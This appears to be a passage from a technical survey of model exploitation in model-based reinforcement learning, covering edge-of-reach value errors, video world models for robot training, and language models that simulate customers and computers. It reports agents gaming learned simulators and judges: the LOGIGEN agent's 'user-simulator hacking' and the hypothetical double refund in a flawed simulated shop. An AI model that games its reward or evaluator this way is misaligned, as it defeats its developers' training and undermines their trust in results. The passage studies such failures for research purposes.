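There is a further complication when a method stops its rollouts after k steps and adds a learned estimate of all later rewards. Write r̂ₜ and rₜ for the imagined and real rewards at step t, V̂ for the estimate at the end of the rollout, and G for the real return from that step on. Then

predicted return − real return = Σ γᵗ(r̂ₜ − rₜ) + γᵏ(V̂ − G),

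where the sum covers the first k steps. Suppose γ = 0.99 and k = 5, and the model predicts all five steps perfectly. If V̂ is 400 and G is 300, the gap is about 95, and the forward model caused none of it.

### Disagreement along the policy's path

A designer without access to the real environment can measure how much an ensemble's members disagree at each step of an imagined rollout and compare this with their disagreement on the recorded data. If they disagree far more on the rollout, the policy's imagined return depends on extrapolation. In a half-cheetah test by Ni and colleagues, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error accumulated over the rollout. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it stays low when all members make the same mistake.

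Disagreement among learned value estimates can give a similar warning. Spieler and Behnke trained five value networks on a task in which a simulated dog had to run. Episodes with more disagreement had lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.93 when the learned policy acted alone and −0.80 when their planner chose the actions. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the actual error in the value estimates, at 0.68 and 0.46 respectively, so it was better at identifying bad episodes than wrong estimates. For example, a dog that falls over may enter unfamiliar states and earn little without having exploited anything.

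### Scoring the policy in a second model

A second model with unrelated errors would not overrate the same plans as the first. In the earlier example, a planner compares 1,000 plans, all truly worth 0, and its estimate for the winning plan averages 3.24. Let ρ be the fraction of the error variance that both models share, for example because both lack data about the side passage. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large in both models, the second model's estimate for that plan averages 3.24ρ.

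When ρ = 0, the second estimate averages 0, so the whole error is visible. When ρ = 0.5, it averages 1.62. When ρ = 0.9, it averages 2.92, so most of a gain that doesn't exist would still appear in the second model. Giving the models different starting weights may do little to lower ρ. Training them on different data should lower it more, but if the designer has to split one dataset in two, each model learns from less data.

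The second model must also stay out of training. A designer who discards policies until one does well in both models is selecting for errors the models share. The next section describes a cross-simulator test of a language agent.

### Training with the true dynamics

The last test repeats the training with the real dynamics in place of the learned model and everything else unchanged. Imagined and real return are then the same for every policy, so the agent can't exploit the model. If training still fails, some other problem is enough to cause failure. The test is practical for simulated benchmarks but not for a physical robot or a patient, because the designer can't reset either to thousands of recorded states.

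In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran this test on offline methods that penalize model uncertainty. The table gives their results for MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, on a scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert).

| Robot and source of data | Learned model | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, half-trained policy | 74.6 | 72.2 |
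| Half-cheetah, record of training | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah, half-trained policy and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, record of training | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, record of training | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

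A perfect model lowered the score by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets, which should not have happened if model error were the only problem. Two of the half-cheetah scores barely changed, so the paper's phrase "completely fail" is too strong for that robot.

An exact model has no uncertainty, so every penalty based on uncertainty is zero. Sims and colleagues argue that all penalty-based methods then reduce to the same procedure, so one set of results covers them all. Their argument fits MOPO, whose rollouts usually last one to five steps, better than MOReL, whose rollouts can last 500. Sims and colleagues also tested MOPO on one Walker2d dataset, using different mixes of the learned model's predictions and the true dynamics. MOPO failed as the predictions became more accurate, even though the researchers tried several penalty weights.

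### States at the edge of reach

The explanation that Sims and colleagues propose concerns how these methods learn values. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will earn if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π. For each transition from s to s′ with reward r, training moves the estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The target relies on the estimate for s′. An error in that estimate usually does only temporary harm, because updates on transitions that start from s′ correct it. With short rollouts, some states never have a transition starting from them, so their errors are never corrected this way.

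Take a corridor of ten squares with the charging dock to the left of square 1. The recorded data cover squares 1 to 3, every rollout starts in one of them and lasts two steps, and the model is perfect. The furthest the robot can go to the right is

square 3 (recorded start) → square 4 → square 5 (rollout ends).

| Transition | Estimate that training corrects | Estimate that the target relies on |
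|---|---|---|
| Square 3 to square 4 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
| Square 4 to square 5 | Square 4 | Square 5 |

No transition starts in square 5, so training never directly corrects the estimate for that square, however many rollouts the robot makes. Sims and colleagues call such a state edge-of-reach, meaning that some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but none can reach it sooner.

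Suppose the network gives square 5 a value of 20, although no real return here can exceed 1. With γ = 0.9, training moves the estimate for going right from square 4 towards 18, and then the estimate for going right from square 3 towards 16.2, so the robot learns to walk away from the dock. In general, an error of ε in the last state's value adds γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the estimate at step t of a k-step rollout.

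The error can also grow because a neural network uses the same weights for every square, so training that raises the estimate for square 4 can also raise the estimate for square 5. Suppose the estimate for square 5 always stays 5% above the one for square 4, and γ is 0.99. If we ignore rewards, each round of updates multiplies both estimates by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. An estimate that starts at 1 passes 10 billion after about 600 rounds. The policy makes this worse because it picks the actions with the highest estimates, which favors overestimated actions over underestimated ones.

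When Sims and colleagues trained an agent with a learned model and no penalty, its value estimates rose above 10 billion. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward per step gives a return of 100 times that reward, so returns that large would require the model to produce rewards of about 100 million per step. The rewards the agent sampled were far smaller.

| Robot and source of data | Average reward per step in the model | With the true dynamics |
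|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, half-trained policy | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, record of training | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy and expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Rewards of this size can produce returns of about 500 at most. The model did not overestimate the rewards, so exploitation of the model can't explain the explosion in the value estimates. The comparison doesn't rule out smaller model errors, such as predicting a slightly wrong position for the robot with an ordinary reward, but it shows that the value estimates were higher than the model's own rewards could produce. A designer can check for this without the real environment, because any estimate above the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ must be wrong.

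Sims and colleagues tested the cause in a simple environment where each action moves the agent a chosen distance across a plane. Every rollout started within a central square and lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. With the true dynamics, performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to aim for places it had no data about, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary state at the edge. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of states during training, the agent learned the task.

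### Correcting the values instead of the model

A designer can't normally supply correct values. The practical remedy that Sims and colleagues propose is Reach-Aware Value Learning, or RAVL. It drops the penalty on the forward model's uncertainty and trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten. Every network learns from the lowest estimate in the ensemble:

Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qⁱ(s′, π(s′))

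The index n is the network being trained, and i runs over the ensemble. Training brings the networks' estimates together in states that it corrects often, but much less in edge-of-reach states. Suppose three networks give a familiar state estimated values of 9.8, 10 and 10.1. The minimum, 9.8, is close to the average. If their estimates for an edge-of-reach state are 2, 10 and 40, the minimum is 2, far below the average of 17.3. An extra term in training keeps the networks from becoming too similar.

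The rule restricts the agent less in RAVL than in model-free offline learning. In the model-free case, the data contain only the old policy's actions, so the rule also lowers the value of new actions in familiar states. In RAVL, the current policy chooses the actions in the rollouts, so the networks also train on them, and the rule mainly affects states that rollouts reach only at the end.

With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96 over the nine datasets in the table above, while the penalty-based procedure averaged 39. With learned models, RAVL averaged 77 over 12 datasets and MOBILE averaged 80, so RAVL came close to the best penalty-based results without any explicit protection against model error. However, Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of RAVL's extra term for the true dynamics. They could not do the same for the penalty-based methods, because the penalty is zero under the true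 dynamics and changing its weight has no effect.

If values were the main problem, the success of penalties on model uncertainty needs explaining. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties lowered the right values by accident, because model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states both increase far from the data. They compared MOPO's penalty with the spread among RAVL's value networks and found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These modest correlations support some overlap between the two problems, but the penalties may also have helped in other ways, including the way their designers intended.

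### Longer rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues designed NEUBAY's long rollouts to make the final value estimate matter less. They extend the error argument to a rollout of H steps. If ε is the error in the final estimate and δⱼ is the error from each update on the way back, the error at the start is at most

Σ γʲδⱼ + γᴴε.

The factor γᴴ shrinks the final error as the rollout gets longer, but the model must then stay accurate for longer. NEUBAY trains 100 networks, uses one of them throughout each rollout, and sets its cutoff at the highest disagreement found in the recorded data. A normalization layer in each network limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without that layer, predicted states in a half-cheetah test diverged after about ten steps.

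The upper quartile of the method's rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps in 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, and its longest rollouts in those tasks ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. Ni and colleagues also tried stricter cutoffs, which ended rollouts at levels of disagreement that some of the recorded data exceeded. The table gives average scores over 12 locomotion datasets.

| Share of recorded data below the cutoff | Average score |
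|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 99% | 45.1 |
| 90% | 22.5 |

Scores fell steeply under a stricter cutoff. If model exploitation were the main danger, they should have risen, because a stricter cutoff exposes the policy to less model error. In the runs that collapsed, value estimates were far higher than the policy's actual performance. These results support the explanation by Sims and colleagues, and they come from different methods and from learned models rather than perfect ones.

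NEUBAY came closest to the best pessimistic methods on the standard locomotion tasks. The table below covers all 33 datasets. For object manipulation and mazes, the last column gives the best model-based method.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, D4RL benchmark | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Locomotion, NeoRL benchmark | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Object manipulation | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
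| Ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Ni and colleagues' method had the highest average score on seven datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where it was among the best methods on 10 of 18 datasets. On narrow, medium-quality data, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. Ni and colleagues chose settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, as Rigter and colleagues did with RAMBO.

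### What model exploitation still explains

The Doom agent clearly exploited its forward model, because its controller had no learned value estimate that could go wrong. The planner that drove the chemical reactor's pressure over its limit also clearly exploited its model. More accurate predictions of the fireballs and the pressure would have helped in both cases.

The collapse of short-rollout offline methods on Hopper and Walker2d came mainly from value learning. It occurred even with a perfect model, and with learned models the value estimates exploded while the rewards stayed normal. A more accurate forward model would not have fixed the collapse, and could have worsened it by shrinking the penalty that was holding the values down.

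Many earlier results are now ambiguous. For example, the penalty that let Yu and colleagues' half-cheetah learn to jump may have kept the policy away from the model's errors, lowered inflated values at the ends of short rollouts, or both. Comparing returns with and without the penalty can't distinguish these explanations. Someone would need to compare the value estimates with the rewards in the model, or repeat the experiment with the true dynamics.

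Penalties on model uncertainty also helped in some cases where edge-of-reach states should matter less. When Ni and colleagues added one to NEUBAY, its score rose from 54 to 106 on Hopper data from a half-trained policy, and from 21 to 36 on a pen-turning task with human demonstrations. NEUBAY's long rollouts already give the final estimates little weight, so model error is a more likely explanation, though the penalty may also have reduced some remaining overestimates. The best penalty weight differed from task to task, and every penalty they tried lowered the average score in the mazes.

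Sims and colleagues acknowledge that forward models for the main benchmarks are unusually accurate, so the value problem dominates. On tasks with camera images, they kept a penalty on the forward model alongside RAVL because it improved results.

Ni and colleagues also discuss ADM-v2, another 2026 method, which runs the model for whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and penalizes uncertainty. Long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could hurt when it was weak. This suggests that model error still matters in long rollouts.

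## Learned simulators for robots and language agents

The state of each simulated hopper or cheetah in the previous sections is a short list of numbers, which a small network can predict closely. Researchers now also train policies inside large generative models, which produce video of a robot at work or the text that a computer system or customer would send back. These models cover far more situations, but they make new kinds of mistakes, such as showing a gripper holding an object it never grasped.

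### Practising in generated video

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Most VLAs learn by imitating human demonstrations, so their skill depends on what the demonstrations cover. Reinforcement learning can improve them beyond what the demonstrations taught, but on a physical robot someone has to reset the scene after every attempt.

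*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) replaced most of the physical attempts with generated ones. The VLA, the policy, takes the current image and picks a short series of actions. A video model, the forward model, generates the next frames from the latest frames and those actions. The VLA then picks its next actions from the generated frames, and the cycle repeats. A third network uses the generated frames to estimate the probability that the robot has completed the task. If the estimate is at least one half, the attempt earns a reward of 1.

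The policy update uses a method called GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. Attempt i with reward Rᵢ gets the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. GRPO needs no learned estimate of later rewards, so the runaway value estimates described in the previous section can't occur here. If training goes wrong, the most likely causes are the video model and the success judge.

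On a difficult task, where the policy seldom succeeds, a single imagined grasp that appears to succeed but would fail in reality can dominate the update. Suppose the robot makes eight imagined attempts at a grasp. If two appear to succeed, each gets a score of 1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. If only one appears to succeed, it gets 2.47 and each failure gets −0.35. Training therefore reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer.

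Jiang and colleagues show such a case. The video model generated a successful grasp, but the real robot failed at the same task. They call a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes a hallucination, and attribute it to compounding error and to the policy drifting away from the video model's training data. Earlier sections described both causes for smaller models.

### Starting late and refreshing the model

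WoVR has three defenses against hallucination. The first is a steadier video model, built from a general video generator with 5 billion parameters. It generates each new stretch of video from the four latest frames and the first frame of the attempt, which stays fixed so that the layout of the scene doesn't drift. During training, the researchers add slight noise to the recent frames so that the model learns to work from imperfect images like the ones it generates. On 512-frame rollouts, the distance between generated and real video, by a standard measure, was 73 for the full model, 77 without the noise and 124 without the fixed first frame.

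The second defense is to start some rollouts shortly before the critical moment. For each task, Jiang and colleagues pick the point where the original policy usually starts to go wrong and give the video model the real frames leading up to it. The model then has to predict only the grasp, not the whole approach. Janner and colleagues also started their short rollouts from recorded states, but picked those states at random. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the real attempt failed. A rollout from the beginning of the task ended in an imagined success, but one from the later starting point correctly predicted the failure.

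The third defense is to retrain the video model on the new policy's behavior. WoVR first collects 1,500 real attempts by the original policy, trains the video model on them, and improves the policy on attempts simulated by the model. It then collects 1,000 real attempts by the improved policy, updates the video model, and continues training the policy. Earlier methods such as MBPO retrained a small model repeatedly as the policy learned, but WoVR updates its video model only once to limit the number of real attempts it needs.

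They tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten robot-arm tasks each. Its conventional simulator stands in for the real environment here. The policies began by imitating a single demonstration of each task, and every reinforcement learning method could use 2,500 attempts per suite in this simulator. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
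|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Reinforcement learning in LIBERO itself | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO, a rival imagination method | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

Training directly on the 2,500 attempts raised the average by only 4 points, because GRPO needs far more attempts than that. A video model trained on the same number of attempts can generate as many more as the available compute allows. WMPO, which treats its video model as an ordinary simulator, gained nothing on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. Policies that started from the full set of demonstrations had less room to improve. Imitation scored 88.1%, WMPO 92.4% and WoVR 96.0%.

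To find out which defenses mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on the Spatial and Object suites.

| Version | Average of Spatial and Object |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.0 |
| Video model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8 |
| Video model trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5 |
| Refreshed model, but every rollout starts from the beginning | 79.7 |
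| Full WoVR | 82.5 |

A thousand more attempts by the original policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand by the improved policy added 6.7. This is good evidence that distribution shift was part of the problem, since only the source of the data differed, not the amount. But the refresh does not account for most of WoVR's lead over WMPO. WMPO averaged 66.6 on these two suites, about 11 points below the version of WoVR that had 2,500 attempts and no refresh. WoVR's better video model probably explains much of that difference.

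The training curves show the kind of gap to watch for, as discussed in the previous section. Before the refresh, the success rate could keep rising in the video model while lagging in LIBERO. After the refresh, the two rates matched more closely.

In tests on physical robots, WoVR raised successes on a Franka arm from 46 to 72 out of 90, while WMPO reached 58. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, WoVR raised them from 14 to 26 out of 90, while WMPO reached 17. The totals are convincing, but each task had only 30 trials, and some differences between the two methods are tiny, such as WoVR's one extra success on the drawer-opening task. All the physical tasks were on a tabletop, and Jiang and colleagues expect errors to accumulate more in longer tasks and with moving robots. They also give no bound on how much return a policy can lose to hallucination.

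### Discounting suspect video

A designer can also try to detect hallucinations and reduce the reward they earn. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused WoVR's video model and added a detector that rates each eight-frame stretch of generated video from 0 (reliable) to 1 (unreliable). To train the detector, they generated video of events that they also had real recordings of. They scored each generated stretch by comparing its appearance, depth and motion with the recording, and included a general rating of image quality. The detector learned to predict this combined score from the generated frames, the actions and two earlier images, so it can also rate generated video that has no matching recording.

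They tested it on 50 stretches, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated. The detector separated the two groups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Image quality alone scored 0.31, so in this small sample, sharp and attractive frames were, if anything, more likely to be wrong.

Training then uses the reduced reward

R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where R is the original reward, H is the detector's rating and α sets the strength of the discount. GRPO limits what this can achieve. Suppose α = 0.3 and a false grasp gets a rating of 0.8. It still earns 0.76, while an attempt that correctly shows a failure earns 0. If the false grasp is the only apparent success in a group of eight, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount entirely, and its score is 2.47, exactly as before.

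The discount has an effect when the group also contains a genuine success. Suppose the detector gives a genuine grasp a rating of 0.1.

| Strength of discount | Score of genuine grasp | Score of false grasp |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| α = 0.3 | 1.86 | 1.34 |
| α = 1 | 2.41 | 0.20 |

MOPO subtracts its penalty from the reward, so a doubtful outcome can score lower than a real failure, which can't happen when the reward is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. This suggests that multiplying should help least at the start of a hard task, when real successes are rare and false ones do the most harm.

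Chen and colleagues compared their method with a version of WoVR that lacked the refresh, and stopped all training after 200 steps.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.5 | 36.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 48.0 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| WoVR without refresh | 69.2 | 49.6 | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| HaWMPO | 77.2 | 52.2 | 61.6 | 63.7 |

Most of the gain came from the Spatial suite. On Goal, the discount lowered the success rate at α = 0.3 and raised it to 66.2% at α = 1, so the right discount strength depends on the task, as it did for MOPO's penalty. The comparison is also a poor guide to how well the full WoVR method performs. Jiang and colleagues got 76% on the Object suite without the refresh, far above the 50% in this comparison, so the two setups must differ in something besides the refresh. On a physical G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40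 trials, the reduced WoVR in 29 and the imitation policy in 27. Chen and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) uses no fresh data. It learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recorded play, practised inside that model, and became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the systems that use imagined trajectories for control. Dreamer 4's success shows that hallucinations need not ruin a policy, even when nobody corrects the model during practice. But the agent's score in the game doesn't measure how much of its imagined return was false.

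### Asking whether a movement looks real

WoVR repairs its video model with new attempts, but these may be dangerous or impossible to collect. *RENEW*, whose three authors also worked on the exploitability theorem, proposes repairing a model with human judgments instead. Most people can't demonstrate how to operate a robot arm, but they can easily spot a mistake such as a cup passing through a table.

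A reward learned from a judge's comparisons depends on what the judge is asked. Suppose a model of a maze lets an agent walk through walls, and a judge compares two imagined runs from the same start to the same goal. One takes seven steps along the corridors, and the other takes three by cutting through a wall. The judge may well choose the shorter run if asked which is better at the task. A reward learned from such answers would then favor walking through walls, giving the policy even more reason to exploit the model's error. The same judge would choose the longer run if asked which is more realistic.

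Automatic success judges have a similar weakness. WoVR's judge checks the generated images for signs of success, so it may reward a banana that jumps onto the plate by itself.

In RENEW, the answers train the forward model directly. For each run σ, let ℓ(σ) be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the steps in it. The model's predicted probability that a judge will find run σ more realistic than run σ′ is

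P(σ preferred to σ′) = 1/(1 + exp(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ))).

The experiments compared single steps, for which the formula reduces to one probability divided by the sum of the two. Suppose the corridor model gives probability 0.9 to the side passage being clear and 0.1 to its being blocked. The formula then gives a 10% chance that a judge will find "blocked" more realistic. If the judge chooses "blocked", training shifts probability from "clear" to "blocked".

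Each answer carries very little information. In small puzzle games, training a model from scratch took about a million answers to match ordinary training on 1,000 recorded steps. At three seconds an answer, that is more than 800 hours of work. The results varied by game. The million answers gave a much lower error than the 1,000 recorded steps in a sliding-tile puzzle, but both models remained poor in the number game 2048.

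RENEW reduces the work by starting from an existing model and collecting answers about the places where an ensemble of three models disagrees most. In one test, each model first trained on 500 recorded steps in a maze. Repairing the models then took 1,600 answers, or about 80 minutes of work at the same speed. The table shows the percentage of steps the models predicted correctly.

| Maze | Before repair | Questions chosen at random | Questions chosen by disagreement |
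|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Choosing the questions also preserved the model's existing accuracy. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, training on 100,000 answers to random questions raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while training on the same number of answers to chosen questions lowered it to 0.026. The paper suggests that training on random questions can overwrite correct predictions.

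In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules of each game, rather than a person, answered the questions, and it made no mistakes. People would make some, and they would be of little help with errors too subtle to see, such as slightly wrong friction. The method chooses questions on which its three models disagree, so it is also likely to miss errors that all three share.

The experiments measured whether the predictions improved but did not include training policies in the repaired models, which was left to later work. A policy could still exploit a few remaining errors. A 10 × 10 maze has up to 400 combinations of square and direction, so a model with 97.2% accuracy may still get about 11 of them wrong, and one wrongly predicted gap in a wall can create a shortcut.

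### Language models that play the customer

Agents built on language models book flights, change orders and edit files. To practise, they need a computer system to act on, and often a person to talk to. Developers can use another language model to simulate either one. This second model is then the forward model, and it generates a reply from the conversation so far and the agent's latest message or command.

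*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to play the customer. It has about 20,000 generated tasks in fields such as travel, banking and health care. Each task has a real database with the company's rules built in, so the database rejects forbidden changes. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer and explains over several turns what they want. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, row by row. The agent also earns partial reward for every change that brings the database closer to the target.

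The program checks only the database, so the agent can't earn that reward with a convincing conversation alone. But the agent has to find out from the customer what to change, and a simulated customer may be easier to question than a real one. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training an agent twice, once with the customer model at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0. At 0.1, the customer replies to the same message in nearly the same words every time.

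The agent with the predictable customer learned faster and earned more training reward. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. The scores of the agent trained at 0.1 rose and then fell, with a sharp drop on the retail tasks after a peak at about 600 to 700 training steps. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or kept improving, and eventually overtook it.

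When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the same benchmark, the performance of the agent trained at 0.1 did not decline, which rules out a general collapse in training. Later versions of the agent did as well as earlier ones with the customer they had trained with, but worse with an unfamiliar one. This is close to the reversal of order that Bhamidipaty and colleagues use to define exploitability.

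Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that the agent found phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. That is plausible, but the agent may instead have grown used to one style of conversation, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the test shows that the skill didn't carry over to another model, but not how either agent would do with people. The remedy resembles the one in the Doom experiment, where a higher temperature made the agent's tricks unreliable. Zeng and colleagues also propose using several models as customers and giving them varied personalities.

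The second-model test from the previous section takes little effort for language agents because many unrelated models are available, but developers can easily leave it out. The best LOGIGEN agent solved 79.5% of the τ²-Bench tasks, up from 40.7% before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and evaluation, so we can't tell from the score whether the agent had adapted to that particular model. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.0, which probably reduced that risk.

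### Language models that play the computer

Building a working database for every task takes a lot of effort. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, had a language model make up the computer's replies as well. Their system, Simia, gives the model o4-mini a description of the available commands, the format of the replies, the conversation so far and one example of a completed task. The model then generates a plausible result for each command, and at the end it labels the attempt a success or a failure.

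An agent could exploit the simulator by getting it to report results that a real system would not give, or exploit the judge by getting it to accept an unfinished task as complete. Yet the agents did well in real software. The researchers compared practice in the simulated environment with practice in the real one on OfficeBench, which tests office work across several programs. The table gives success rates in the real software, in percent.

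| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Tasks with two programs | Tasks with three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Imitation, then practice in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Imitation, then practice in the simulated environment | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the simulator's error messages. When an agent scheduled a meeting at a bad time, the real software returned a short, fixed message. The simulator returned a longer one that identified the overlap with a lunch break, so the agent could correct its plan. The longer message was a wrong prediction of the software's reply, but it was still useful for training because it helped the agent without changing which plans were good.

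The practice was also brief, at 64 training steps, whereas LOGIGEN's agent began to decline only after 600. The comparison is rough because the steps in the two experiments differ in size, but Simia's agents probably had much less opportunity to find weaknesses in their simulator. On τ²-Bench, the same kind of practice added only about 2 to 3 points to the average score, and the researchers did not compare it with practice in the real environment.

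Simia also has a version without reinforcement learning, in which the agent imitates complete conversations that a language model invented. With equal amounts of data, imitating invented conversations worked about as well as imitating real ones on two sets of benchmarks, and better on τ²-Bench. An agent that only imitates can copy the simulator's mistakes, but it doesn't search for mistakes that increase reward.

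In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained two language models specifically to predict what computer systems will do. The larger model has 397 billion parameters. The team trained them on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven settings, including web search, command-line terminals and Android phones. The models reason step by step before they predict the system's reply.

Designers can instruct these models to create particular difficulties. For example, they can specify a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so that a large software installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. They can also have the simulator return only part of a result, so that the agent must take further steps to get the rest. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that agents trained in such simulations improved more than agents trained only in real environments, and attributes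 the advantage to difficulties that are rare or absent in real environments. The result is therefore stronger evidence that simulators provide useful, varied practice than that their ordinary predictions are accurate.

### How reliable the simulated computer is

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured that accuracy directly, using 400 commands from 167 small computer systems, such as one that manages investment funds. For each command, the researchers gave a language model the complete state of the system and the code that carries out the command. The model had to predict the reply and every change to the stored data. The researchers then ran the code and compared the results with the model's predictions.

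All seven models tested were nearly perfect when a command left the data unchanged, but much worse when it changed something. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that simulated the customer in LOGIGEN.

| Changes to the stored data | Reply exactly right | New data exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

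With three to six changes, the model's reply was right in 76.5% of cases and its data in 8.5%. So in at least 68% of cases, the reply was exactly right but the data was wrong. An agent in training would see nothing unusual. It might cancel an order, receive the correct confirmation and continue in a simulated shop where the order still exists. A policy could learn to exploit this, for instance by collecting a refund for the same order twice.

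The test is strict in that a single wrong field makes the whole answer wrong, and some fields, such as the time the command ran, may be impossible to work out from the information given. The models also answered without extended reasoning, which Simia's and Qwen-AgentWorld's simulators use. But the test is lenient in that it supplies the full state before every command. A simulator in a long conversation may have to reconstruct the state from everything that has happened so far, including its own earlier mistakes.

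Simia's good results are hard to explain given these error rates, unless many of the errors don't affect which behavior earns reward. For example, a wrong date in a log file seldom matters to an agent scheduling a meeting. But Liu and colleagues did not train agents against the seven models, so it is unknown how many of the errors a policy could exploit.

They did find that a model with 4 billion parameters, trained to work through the code step by step, predicted the new data more accurately than all seven of the larger models. LOGIGEN avoids this kind of error by keeping the data in a real database. It uses a language model only to simulate the customer, whose replies no program can compute, so the simulated customer is the only part its agent could exploit.

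## Paying an agent for prediction error

In the failures described so far, the agent practised on outcomes that the forward model predicted. The other use of a forward model is to calculate a reward while the agent acts in the real environment. The oldest such reward, which researchers call curiosity, is the model's prediction error. A model usually predicts badly where it has little data, so the reward should draw the agent to unfamiliar places until the model has learned them.

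### What the agent earns

When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, it earns

r = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖².

Here φ converts an observation into a list of numbers, called its features, and the forward model f predicts the features of the next observation. In the simplest version, φ leaves the observation unchanged, so for a camera image r is the prediction error over all the pixels. If the task has its own reward, the agent usually receives the sum of that reward and r.

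With φ changing nothing, let m be the average of the states that can follow s and a. The expected reward then splits into two parts:

E‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² = ‖f(s, a) − m‖² + E‖s′ − m‖²

expected reward = learnable error + noise

The split is exact because s′ − m averages zero, so the cross term disappears. For example, passers-by leave the door open (1) or shut (0) at random, each half the time, so the best prediction is m = 0.5. A model that predicts 0.8 has a learnable error of 0.3² = 0.09 and a noise term of 0.25, so the agent's average reward for looking at the door is 0.34. Training can reduce this to 0.25 but no lower.

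Models that output probabilities have the same problem. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the outcome, and the model puts the chance of an open door at 0.8 when the door is open half the time, the agent receives an average of 1.32 bits per look. One bit of that is the door's entropy. Murphy notes that the remainder, here 0.32 bits, goes to zero once the model matches the true probabilities, even for unpredictable states. But an agent would need to know the entropy to subtract it and keep only the remainder.

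The agent may not be able to eliminate all of the "learnable" error in the first part of the sum. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only the first makes error a good guide to where an agent should explore, but the agent receives a single number and can't tell which cause produced it.

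### The noisy television

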